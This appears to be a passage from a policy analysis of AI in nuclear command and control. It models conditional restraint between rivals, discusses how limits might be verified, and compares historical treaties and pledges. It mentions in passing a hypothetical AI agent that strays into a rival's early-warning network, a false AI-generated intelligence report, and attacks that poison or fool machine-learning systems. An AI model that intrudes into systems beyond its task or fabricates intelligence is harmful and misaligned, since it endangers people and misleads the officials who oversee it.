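For warning and decision support, K can even be negative. Software that helps officers recognise a false alarm makes its owner safer, so a state should want it whatever its rivals do. The rival may benefit too. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) describes better early warning as a way to strengthen deterrence and reduce the risk of nuclear war, which would make H negative as well. Banning all AI from early warning would then leave both states worse off.

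Restraint is harder to judge for software that replaces people's assessments to save time. Such software can do harm even when people make the final decision. Horowitz and colleagues describe how American crews of the Patriot air-defence system, who had the final say on whether to fire, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Investigators blamed, among other things, a habit of trusting the system without question.

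A state might accept that risk if AI let its rival plan and carry out an attack faster. Each minute saved would then be worth more, so B_A would rise. But this argument applies only to speed. If a rival's leaders start taking advice from a language model, the state gains no time by doing the same.

Copying a rival's AI adviser might not gain a state anything else either. In Payne's simulated crises, the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of those at or above the threshold of tactical nuclear use. More often the opponent escalated in return. Because the games rewarded escalation, these figures are weak evidence about advice to a real government, but they do not support the idea that copying a rival's AI adviser would protect a state from it.

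A state is tempted to use AI to track its rival's forces whether or not the rival does the same, because tracking is useful in both cases and mistakes in peacetime do little harm. Promises of self-restraint are therefore weakest here, and by Lin's reasoning this is also where a state most needs its rival to accept a limit.

Jervis saw a similar problem with submarines. Submarine-launched missiles are little use for finding the other side's submarines, so both sides can build them without threatening each other. Anti-submarine forces do pose a threat, and a state could reassure its rival by doing without them. Jervis thought it might not, because it may need the research to learn whether its own submarines are safe and the forces to protect shipping from submarines that carry no nuclear missiles. He thought that a navy could, with difficulty, separate protecting shipping from hunting missile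 submarines, or that the United States might give up some protection for its shipping to reassure Moscow.

Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that a disarming strike would require locating missiles and submarines in real time. If machine learning could do that, the temptation would be stronger.

The hunter may also be underestimating its own loss. A rival that fears for its missiles may prepare to launch them on warning, which would make its false alarms more dangerous to the hunter. Lin gives another example, in which a military lets an AI system attack satellites with non-nuclear weapons. If the satellites also serve the other side's nuclear forces, that side may see a nuclear threat in what the attacker meant as a conventional strike.

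Suppose a government took such reactions into account and raised K from 10 to 13. With gains of 12 and 15, it would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, and it would restrain itself if it was at least 67% confident that its rival would too. That is a demanding condition, but evidence of the rival's restraint could now change the government's decision.

### Submarines at sea and missiles in silos

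The same use of AI can produce different results in states with different forces. If a state has several missile submarines at sea that its rival cannot find, faster warning or automated launch adds little to its force, so B_A stays low whatever the rival does.

Once its rival acquires faster weapons or better tracking, each minute saved may determine whether a state with only a few missiles in known silos can retaliate at all. Its B_A might be 15, compared with 6 for the submarine state. If K is 10 for both, the submarine state restrains itself whatever its rival does, while the silo state needs some confidence that its rival will also show restraint.

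Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to choose at the same moment as its rival, because it can first watch what the rival does. His example is Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait to see whether a disturbance on the Continent became serious. Austria had strong neighbours and would already be in danger by the time an aggressor revealed itself.

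Horowitz and colleagues apply this logic to automation. They expect states that are confident in their second-strike forces to see little advantage in risky automation, while states that doubt theirs will accept more risk. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Horowitz again singled out states with unstable second-strike forces when he discussed the risks of war at machine speed.

Chinese officials, for example, worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they feared that the United States could destroy their forces without warning. American officials worried more about false alarms. These findings come from research from 2018, and China's larger arsenal and newer warning systems may have changed its officials' view.

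Automation also endangers the silo state most. If that state plans to launch on warning, a false alarm could start a war, while the submarine state could safely ignore it. So K may be high in the same states where B_A is high, and it is hard to say in general which will outweigh the other. A government thinking about a neighbor's recent missile test will probably give more weight to B_A than one that has just been through a false alarm.

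A vulnerable state can make its restraint depend less on its rival's by changing its forces. Lin notes that a state that gave up its silo missiles would no longer have to fire them on warning. This works only if the state has, or can afford, weapons that are more likely to survive an attack. The United States has both silos and submarines, so it could take this step more easily than a state with only silos.

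The stronger rival can help too. Jervis recounts that around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union built better-protected missiles. The same reasoning applies to AI. If the United States wants North Korea to keep people in charge of its launches, it has to consider how its own tracking of North Korean launchers affects Kim Jong Un's confidence in them. Limiting the stronger state's tracking might do more to preserve human control in the weaker one than a matching promise about launch decisions.

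### The case that launch restraint is conditional too

One argument for doubting that any state's restraint is unconditional starts from a standard problem in nuclear strategy. Commanders want their weapons always to work when the leader orders a launch and never to go off otherwise. Scott Sagan, whose work Horowitz and colleagues cite, calls it effectively impossible to achieve both. Human control helps with the second goal, but it may fail at the first if the leader is dead, the communication links are down or the officers do not believe the order.

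A rival's AI could make all of these failures more likely. It could help the rival find the leader and the missiles, break into the communication links, and fake messages from the capital, which would make the person in the loop a target. If the rival concluded that retaliation was unlikely, it might attack, and the loss could be far greater than the expected loss from an accidental launch. In that case, B_A would exceed K and the state would automate.

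On this argument, a state might give up human control in response to its rival's tracking systems, or to weapons that have nothing to do with AI, even if the rival has not automated its own launch decisions. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that steers itself, is only a partial example, because it automates delivery and there is no evidence that it makes the launch decision. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as a response to American missile defences.

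The weak point is the size of B_A, which should include only what automation adds to the next best option. Suppose protecting retaliation is worth 15 to a threatened state, and mobile launchers and officers with authority to retaliate would provide 12 of that. Automation then adds only 3, well short of a K of 10. Replacing the officers with software would also give the rival a different target, since Horowitz and colleagues note that an enemy can fool a machine-learning system with deceptive inputs or corrupt the data it learns from.

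Some states lack these other options. A poor country may not be able to afford submarines or enough mobile launchers, and a dictator may be afraid to give his officers launch authority. If such a state faces a much stronger enemy, its restraint on launch could well depend on its enemy's. The Soviet Union feared a strike on its leaders in the 1980s, but it probably kept people in Perimeter's bunker anyway. One case from 40 years ago doesn't prove much, but it suggests that the fear has to be extreme, or the alternatives very poor, before a government removes the last person from the launch process.

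### Misperception, factions and third states

In the model, each state is a single decision-maker who knows the four quantities. Real leaders act on their beliefs about these quantities, which can be badly wrong. Before 1914, European governments thought that whoever attacked first would have a great advantage. As Jervis points out, trenches and machine guns in fact favoured the defender, and each side could have made itself safer by digging in. A government that overestimates how much AI helps an attacker may likewise believe B_A is high when it is very low.

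Software can contribute to such mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that compared American and Soviet power and was meant to show leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. Soviet alarm peaked during a NATO exercise in 1983. A modern decision-support system could similarly distort p, the estimate of the rival's intentions on which conditional restraint depends in the model.

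Factions inside a government may also face different gains and losses. A contractor or a military service can gain from a new system while the whole country bears the risk of an accident, so it will favour automation at values of K and B that should lead the state to refuse. Jervis expected cooperation to be especially hard where a military-industrial complex wants arms for their own sake. But some of the pressure is against automation. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's nuclear command, General Robin Rand, said of the new B-21 bomber that he liked "the man in the loop" very much, particularly for nuclear missions.

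A rival's restraint can matter very little to a ruler who fears his own army. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime worried about a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Its B_R would be high even if every foreign rival kept its promises, so inspecting those rivals could not reassure it.

Most nuclear-armed states have more than one rival, as India does with China and Pakistan. Suppose a conditional state gains 2 from automating if all its rivals are restrained and 15 if at least one has automated. With a single rival that it considers 60% likely to be restrained, it would hold back, because it needs only 38%. With two such rivals that decide independently, the chance that both are restrained is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, which is below 38%, so it would automate.

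One state's decision can also affect states outside the original rivalry. If American tracking led China to automate more of its warning system, India might respond to China, and Pakistan to India, although neither Washington nor Islamabad had the other in mind. A deal between two governments would cover one link in that chain. Pakistan's restraint might then depend on what the United States does in the Pacific, which an agreement between India and Pakistan could not settle.

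## How far compliance could be verified

A state that will limit its use of AI only if its rival does the same needs some idea of whether the rival is complying. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin concludes that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

Lin contrasts AI with the weapons limited by Cold War treaties, which each side could generally see. Satellites could observe missile tests and the construction of missile silos and submarines. AI work goes on out of sight, mostly for civilian purposes. Lin argues that inspections wouldn't help much, because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is actually running, and a determined government could easily disguise that code's purpose.

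A government could also show inspectors a compliant program and install a different one after they left. Copying software takes minutes, while building a banned missile takes months and involves factories and test flights that a rival may notice.

### Testing the argument

Satellites can't detect software, as Lin says, but an automated launch system also needs hardware. American intelligence tracked a 1984 test of the rockets used in the Soviet Perimeter system, but the flight did not reveal whether a person had to act before the launch order went out. A rival may therefore be able to detect the hardware without learning whether a launch requires human action.

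Nuclear treaties also dealt with differences that no satellite could see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried their warheads differently.

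Trained experts can check such a measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no equivalent test. Some researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

Machine learning makes code harder to verify than Lin's argument suggests. Inspectors could, in principle, read the instructions in an ordinary program, but a machine learning model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and Lin himself says that people generally can't turn those numbers into rules they understand. Even with full access, an inspector might be unable to predict how the model would respond to an ambiguous radar picture.

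To verify a limit on AI in the launch decision, inspectors may need to confirm only that the software cannot reach the launch equipment, without knowing what the software does. For example, if an order can pass only when two officers turn keys that close a circuit, inspectors can examine the circuit, whatever program is on the other side of it.

Limits on AI in warning and assessment are harder to verify because they depend on what the software is used to decide and how much officers rely on it. Lin's argument is strongest for these functions, but it is also strong for AI that tracks a rival's forces. That rival can watch some of the ships and drones that collect the data, but it can't tell whether the algorithms are used to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles or other submarines.

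### What nuclear inspectors counted

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews how states have checked three kinds of nuclear agreement.

| Agreements | What states reported | How others checked |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation treaties | The amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory | Inspectors measured material, checked the layout of facilities and kept them under surveillance; intelligence agencies passed on tips about secret sites |
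| American and Soviet or Russian arms limits | Under the stricter treaties, the number, types and locations of all limited weapons | Satellites, radar tracking of missile tests, and on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurements |
| Nuclear test bans | No inventory comparable to the other two | Sensors, including a network of 300 stations, that detect acoustic waves and airborne particles from explosions |

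Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind. These systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is good, even though it would omit any violation that nobody discovered.

Weaker verification systems did worse. Early nonproliferation inspections focused on sites that states had declared and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

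An inspection system for NC3 would have the same weakness if it relied on a list of declared command posts. It would also have a new one, because a program can run in any number of places at once. Inspectors can check nuclear material against an account because a kilogram in one building can't also be in another. A treaty could count launch posts, officers or computer chips, but counting copies of a program would be close to meaningless.

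The comparison also suggests starting with limited verification. Baker notes that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. International inspectors checked research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

### People, procedures and wiring

Compliance might be partly verifiable because human control leaves evidence outside the code. A state that wants officers to check its warnings has to recruit and train them, give them procedures and let them make some of the decisions. None of this evidence would be conclusive, and the state would have to give up some secrecy to share any of it.

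| Evidence | What it would show | What it would miss | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing, training and written procedures | Whether a state still employs people to check warnings | Officers who approve whatever the screen reports | Which people the system depends on |
| Physical separation of software from launch equipment | Whether software at that site can send a launch order | Hidden connections and other sites | How orders travel, and where an enemy could cut them |
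| Declarations | Where a state says it uses AI | Whatever it leaves out | Little, unless they are detailed |
| Observed exercises | Whether officers reject a false alarm in front of visitors | How they behave in a real crisis | What sort of attack they might dismiss |
| Visits to command posts | The layout, equipment and crew on that day | Software installed afterwards | Locations and weak points |
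| Monitoring of computing resources | Large data centres and training runs | A small model in a command post | Commercial and military work at those data centres |

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. If a firebreak is software, a rival could check it no more easily than the rest of the code. A physical break in the launch circuit is easier to examine, but inspectors would have to be sure they had seen every route by which an order could reach the missile.

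Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on what they have done to reduce the risks. He calls for independent audits too, but doesn't say who would carry them out. An auditor from the country being audited could reassure its parliament, but a rival would probably want auditors of its own or from a neutral state.

Detailed declarations are more useful than general ones, even if nobody audits them. A statement that "humans remain in control" is hard to prove false, but if a government declares that two officers at each warning centre must phone a radar site before reporting an attack, a rival can compare that with its own intelligence. A government caught lying about such a procedure couldn't easily blame a difference in interpretation.

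Exercises could test human control directly. Lin recommends designing AI functions so that people can carry on if the software fails. A state that followed this advice could turn the software off in front of foreign observers and have the crew handle a simulated attack. This would show that the crew could still do the work, but not that the crew would do the work itself when the software was running.

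Foreign observers might learn too much from a realistic exercise. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles. If observers saw officers dismiss alarms of small attacks as probable errors, their government would learn that a small attack might gain it a few minutes.

### Computing resources

Baker is more optimistic than Lin about verifying AI agreements, mainly because he considers a different activity, the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. Data centres for this purpose are hard to hide, and mechanisms built into the chips might help inspectors check how their owners use them. Baker thinks that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation would include developing affordable ways to inspect the hardware without revealing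 the data on it.

Such a system could show a rival that a military was training a very large model. It might also reveal an unusually large effort to process sonar or satellite data, although the data centre could instead be running weather forecasts.

Chip monitoring would reveal very little about the use of AI in a command post. A program that sorts radar tracks can be small enough to run on one ordinary server. A military could train it long before an agreement came into force, or adapt a civilian model. Copying the finished model to an early-warning centre would not require a large computing facility. Chip monitoring also can't show whether officers ever overrule the program.

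States may resist even this limited monitoring for reasons unrelated to nuclear AI. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it allows some sales under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A complete Chinese inventory of chips could show Washington which purchases had evaded its controls, so China might refuse to provide one even if it had no AI in its nuclear forces.

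### Reassuring a rival without arming it

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that monitoring which reveals enough to reassure a rival may also reveal enough to endanger the state that allows it. Two states might both prefer mutual restraint and still fail to agree, because no inspection arrangement would reveal enough for one to trust the other without putting the other at risk.

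The problem is particularly serious for NC3, because a command system depends more on concealment than a missile base does. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as Baker notes, and missile silos are hard to hide from satellites. An inspector who confirmed that a person must approve each launch would probably learn where that person sits and how the order gets out, which would help an enemy plan a decapitation strike.

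The danger also differs between states. If a state has several missile submarines at sea, a visitor to one of its command posts learns nothing about where they are. The danger is greater for a state with a few missiles in silos and one bunker for its leader, because it has few backups. Such a state is under pressure to launch quickly, so its rivals have the most reason to inspect it, but it also has the most reason to refuse. North Korea would be an extreme case.

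An instrument can reduce the conflict if it confirms one fact and reveals little else. The neutron measurements under the INF Treaty came fairly close to this, distinguishing a banned missile from a permitted one with little disruption to the missile force. A similar instrument for AI would have to confirm that a system waits for a person before acting, but not record how the system works. It would be easier to build for a launch circuit than for an early-warning centre, where inspectors would need to know how carefully someone is thinking.

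### How much evidence is enough

A state may need much less than the "high-confidence verification" Lin writes about. In the model of conditional restraint, a state with gains of 2 and 15 and a loss of 10 from automating holds back if it is at least 5/13 (about 38%) confident in its rival's restraint. Suppose it starts at 25% and then receives a clean inspection report.

The calculation is easier with odds. A confidence of 25% means odds of 1 to 3 that the rival is restrained, and 5/13 means odds of 5 to 8. Evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that a compliant rival would get a clean report divided by the chance that a cheat would. The ratio the state needs is

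(5/8) ÷ (1/3) = 15/8, or about 1.9

If a compliant rival passes the inspection 95% of the time, a passing report would change this state's decision even if a cheating rival also passed about half the time.

The confidence a state needs depends heavily on the stakes. If B_A, the gain from automating when the rival has automated too, is 100 instead of 15, the state needs to be 90/98, or about 92%, confident. Starting from 25%, it needs a ratio of about 34, so the same inspection would have to catch a cheat more than 97% of the time.

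Random visits show what these ratios might mean in practice. Imagine that a rival has 50 launch posts and has secretly automated 10 of them. Inspectors choose five at random and always recognise an automated post when they see one. The chance that they miss all 10 is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46), or about 31%

A compliant rival always passes, so a clean report is about 3.2 times as likely from a compliant rival as from one that is cheating. That ratio is enough for the state that needs 1.9, but the state that needs 34 would have to ask for 14 visits.

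Now suppose the rival has put a single automatic switch in one central station, as a system like Perimeter might, and the station is one of the 50 sites. Inspectors making five visits would have a 10% chance of finding it. A clean report would be 1.1 times as likely from a compliant rival as from this one, and would raise the state's confidence from 25% to 27%. If the station wasn't on the list, inspectors would learn nothing about it from the visits. They would do better to ask for access to the few sites from which a computer could control the whole force, but those are the sites a state most wants to hide.

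Repeating an inspection helps only if the new evidence is partly independent of the old. A government that has fooled one team with a false control panel can probably fool the next one with the same panel. Combining staffing records, a visit and an intelligence report works better, because a cheating government would have to falsify all three consistently.

Inspections can also end restraint between two states that are both complying. Suppose a state is 60% confident that its rival is complying, which is enough for it to hold back without inspections. If a compliant rival fails 5% of inspections and a cheating one fails 50%, a single failure lowers that confidence to 13%, and the state automates. With one inspection a year, a fully compliant rival would have a 40% chance of failing at least once in 10 years. An agreement would need a way to follow up a failed inspection before either state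 acted on it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, evidence works by deterring cheating. Suppose a state that cheats gains 2 units a year until its rival discovers it, and loses 15 a year from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the yearly chance of discovery reaches about 1.5%. For a leader who expects to lose power soon and has a discount factor of 0.5, that chance must reach about 13%.

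A banned system may well be hard to keep secret. If 10 people know about it, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak is about 10% a year. But the rival also has to believe the leak and recognize it as evidence of a breach. This is doubtful for software that hunts submarines, because its owner can say it is meant for conventional war. Automation can also reduce the number of people who know, which makes a leak less likely.

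All these figures depend on invented gains and losses, and no government could estimate its real ones so precisely. They do show that calling compliance "unverifiable" is too simple, because poor evidence may be enough for a state that can survive being cheated. A state that could lose its whole deterrent would need evidence that nobody currently knows how to collect.

### Agreeing on a level of risk

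Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, accept that there is no simple way to verify promises of human control. They propose that states instead agree on safety goals, such as keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year. Each state could then choose its own combination of people and machines to meet the goal.

The idea comes from civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. Engineers estimate such risks with event trees, which follow an initial fault through each safeguard that could stop it.

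In an invented example, NC3 software reports a non-existent attack once in 10 years. Other systems fail to correct the error one time in 100, operators fail to notice it one time in 100, and the leader then launches one time in 100. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million. If automation bias leads the operators to miss half the errors that reach them, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000, even though a human is still in the loop.

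Assessing how likely the software and its operators are to fail is a better way to think about safety than asking only whether a person is present, but it would not make verification easier. A rival would need to know how often the software fails and how the operators perform, and a state would probably guard those figures more closely than its staffing rules. Saltini and Pan concede that states may be unable to quantify the risks with confidence. A shared method could still help specialists compare how they look for errors, and a government could use it on its own forces without disclosing the result.

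### Talking without inspecting

Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps to make military activity more transparent and help rivals communicate. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the recent arrangements between the United States and China as such measures, since they include no verification or enforcement. Fujimoto and Benz similarly distinguish arms control, which sets limits, from confidence-building, which tries to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation.

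The arrangements date from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry described both similarly but called the talks an AI dialogue. China's account of the summit also said that AI "must be kept under human control". Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build.

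The channel's value depends on details that the governments had not made public by November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

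If an American AI agent got into a Chinese early-warning network by accident, Beijing might take this as preparation for an attack. A call could then be very useful, because Washington could explain what had happened and help shut the agent down. China would have no proof that the explanation was true, but it could check whether the intrusion stopped when the Americans said it would, which would be some evidence.

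A channel could also help when a government receives bad information. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries. A leader who could ask the other side about such a report would have another source to compare with it, even if he didn't fully trust the answer.

The September agreement scheduled another exchange by November. Earlier that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that they should communicate more about AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*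 (2026). It is unclear whether the incident channel was working by the end of the month.

Bessent claimed that the leaders had also agreed to involve humans in military decisions, but VOA points out that this is not in any written statement from the talks. Even if both countries admitted inspectors, they could not verify compliance because there is no agreed text to compare the evidence with. It would be sensible for the dialogue to get both governments to write down the same sentence and then say which steps it covers.

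A promise of human control should do little to change a suspicious state's mind, because a government that is cheating can make it as easily as one that isn't. The likelihood ratio of such a promise is therefore close to 1, and a state that put the chance of compliance at 25% beforehand would still put it at about 25% afterward. Details that a rival can check are stronger evidence, as are changes that would be expensive to reverse, such as rebuilding launch equipment so that people have to operate it.

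Some benefits of technical exchange don't depend on trust. If American engineers explained how they test warning software for false alarms, Chinese engineers could try the method and see whether it worked. Each country would be safer if the other made fewer mistakes, whether or not either kept its promises. Triolo adds that the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information, so the exchange would have to cover methods but not the weaknesses they had found.

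Either government can easily abandon these measures. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. War on the Rocks argues that a departure from expected behaviour can give early warning. If China had explained its warning exercises to the United States every year for a decade and then refused, American analysts would have reason to look more closely, though they would not know why it had refused.

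## How binding treaties and voluntary pledges have held in past cases

Unlike a pledge or a hotline, a binding treaty on AI in nuclear operations would create obligations under international law, but it would not give anyone the power to enforce them. States have signed treaties and made pledges about other weapons, some with inspections and some without, and have broken some of both.

### What a treaty adds to a promise

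Ratification is the most visible difference between a treaty and a voluntary pledge. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president has to win over senators who may still be in office when a later president wants to withdraw. Most arms control treaties also require a country to give some months' notice and state its reasons before withdrawing. Some set up a commission to hear complaints, and a few allow inspectors onto military bases.

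Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, notes that a determined government can still leave a treaty in practice, whether or not the text allows it. In his account, a treaty makes a promise more credible because the country stakes its reputation on keeping it. Governments choose informal agreements when they want to risk less of their reputation, avoid a fight over ratification, settle something quickly and quietly, or stay free to change their minds. These agreements can cover important subjects, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

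The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states make their promises even less believable by choosing non-binding texts or leaving out monitoring, when international law offers so little enforcement. One possible reason, suggested by the current pledges on human control, is that a government may prefer a promise it can revise when it doesn't know how useful AI will be in ten years.

Informal agreements can also hide a disagreement. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed basic principles for relations between their countries. Lipson calls the text vague and says it wrongly suggested that Washington accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which has no published text, could hide a disagreement in the same way.

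An unratified treaty can work as a conditional pledge, as SALT II did for several years. President Carter signed the treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Ronald Reagan criticised it, yet his State Department announced in March 1981 that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. In June 1985 Reagan repeated this promise, but he accused Moscow of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited and reserved the right to respond in proportion. The United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits in late 1986.

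### Good compliance and easy promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argue that nobody can measure how well states keep their agreements in general. They find it more useful to assume that states tend to comply than that states cheat whenever it pays. They attribute many breaches to ambiguous text, a lack of means to comply, or changed circumstances rather than to a calculation of advantage. So they would judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is acceptable given its purpose, not by whether every party obeys every clause.

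Agreements rely more on openness than on punishment. A government that expects others to discover a violation also expects to lose much of the benefit, so it may not cheat even without the threat of sanctions. Habit also helps. One example is the early years of the world trade agreement known as GATT, when many of the officials who met to apply the rules had written them and would have found a violation personally embarrassing.

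Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but doubt that this means much. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to keep violating.

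On this view, the important feature of an agreement is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. In their model, a threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut. A larger cut makes cheating more tempting, so the threatened suspension must be longer. Even a threat to end cooperation forever could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

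The same logic applies to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which mutual automation costs each state 15 per period. Suppose that a state cheats for one period, and its rival answers by automating for n periods before both return to restraint. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threat works if the gain from cheating is no more than

15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ)

One period of retaliation is enough to deter a state that would gain 2 by breaking the agreement, but deterring a state that would gain 40 takes four periods. The total loss from retaliation can never exceed 135, so the threat of it would not deter a state that expected to gain more than that.

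A promise to keep people in charge of the launch decision is shallow for a state that would keep them there anyway. If every government kept such a promise for 30 years, that record would be weak evidence of whether they would honour a ban on using AI to track missile submarines. Such a ban would be deep, because most states with the technology want to use it.

A treaty can also fail to solve a problem even when all its members comply. Chayes and Chayes cite the whaling convention, whose quotas were so high that the whale population collapsed even though members kept to them. A rule that covers only the last step before a launch could fail in a similar way if software came to decide everything before that step.

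### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He extended the pledge to toxins in February 1970. He did not make the pledge conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same.

The United States gave up little by this decision. The weapons acted slowly, and nobody could be sure where the wind would carry them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had good reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

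The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, made the ban legally binding. It has no inspectors. A party can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. A civilian organisation called Biopreparat concealed much of the work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had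 existed.

The Soviet programme stayed secret for well over a decade because most of its staff knew only their own part of it and few could travel or speak to foreigners. If each of 10,000 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a programme in a given year, somebody would almost certainly reveal it in the first year. Estimates that treat each person as independent, including the one given earlier for a secret AI system, therefore probably overstate the chance of a leak in a closed state.

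The United States has not resumed its offensive biological weapons programme, despite evidence that Moscow kept one. Instead, it joined Britain in pressing Moscow, and in September 1992 the three countries agreed to visits to one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and the United States has since accused Russia of still having an offensive programme.

Reagan did not rebuild the biological arsenal, although the suspicion was already public in 1980, when relations with the Soviet Union were very bad. The proof arrived only as the Soviet Union was collapsing, when restraint may have been easier. Reagan's policy on chemical weapons was different. The United States had also stopped making those in 1969, while keeping a stockpile for retaliation, but it resumed production in December 1987, with the Soviet stockpile as the main justification. It treated the biological limit as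 unconditional and the chemical one as conditional, even though the rival was the same, probably because its generals saw some use for chemical weapons and very little for germs.

The American example did not persuade the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying. Nixon had opened the main American weapons laboratory to other research, but a suspicious government could still believe that weapons work continued at another laboratory.

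Even the American government did not ensure that all its own staff complied. In 1975 a Senate committee heard that a CIA scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin for five years, despite the president's order and without his superiors noticing. A government that decides to limit its own use of AI can expect similar lapses.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He took bombers off alert and asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps.

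Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with a very similar list, and Yeltsin added to it in January 1992. By contrast, the two countries had needed nine years to negotiate the START I treaty, which they signed in July 1991.

None of these announcements was legally binding, and no inspectors checked whether they were carried out. Bush took his first steps unilaterally, as he had said he would, but he clearly hoped the Soviets would reciprocate. The failed coup in Moscow that August had made him worry about who controlled thousands of small Soviet nuclear weapons. Reducing them mattered more to him than keeping American ones intended mainly for targets in eastern European countries that had left the Soviet alliance.

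Both countries carried out most of what they had promised. The United States reported in July 1992 that it had brought home the weapons covered by its withdrawals. Russia's compliance is harder to judge because outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal differed by thousands of weapons. The United States has since accused Russia of failing to eliminate all its short-range ground-based warheads. Russia has replied that its pledges were goodwill gestures and not obligations, an argument that would have been harder to make under a treaty.

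The United States responded mildly for a long time. It kept reducing its tactical weapons and retired its nuclear sea-launched cruise missile in the early 2010s. In 2023 Congress ordered a replacement, which would put tactical nuclear weapons back on attack submarines. The navy does not expect to have it until the 2030s, so reversing that part of the 1991 promise will have taken more than a decade.

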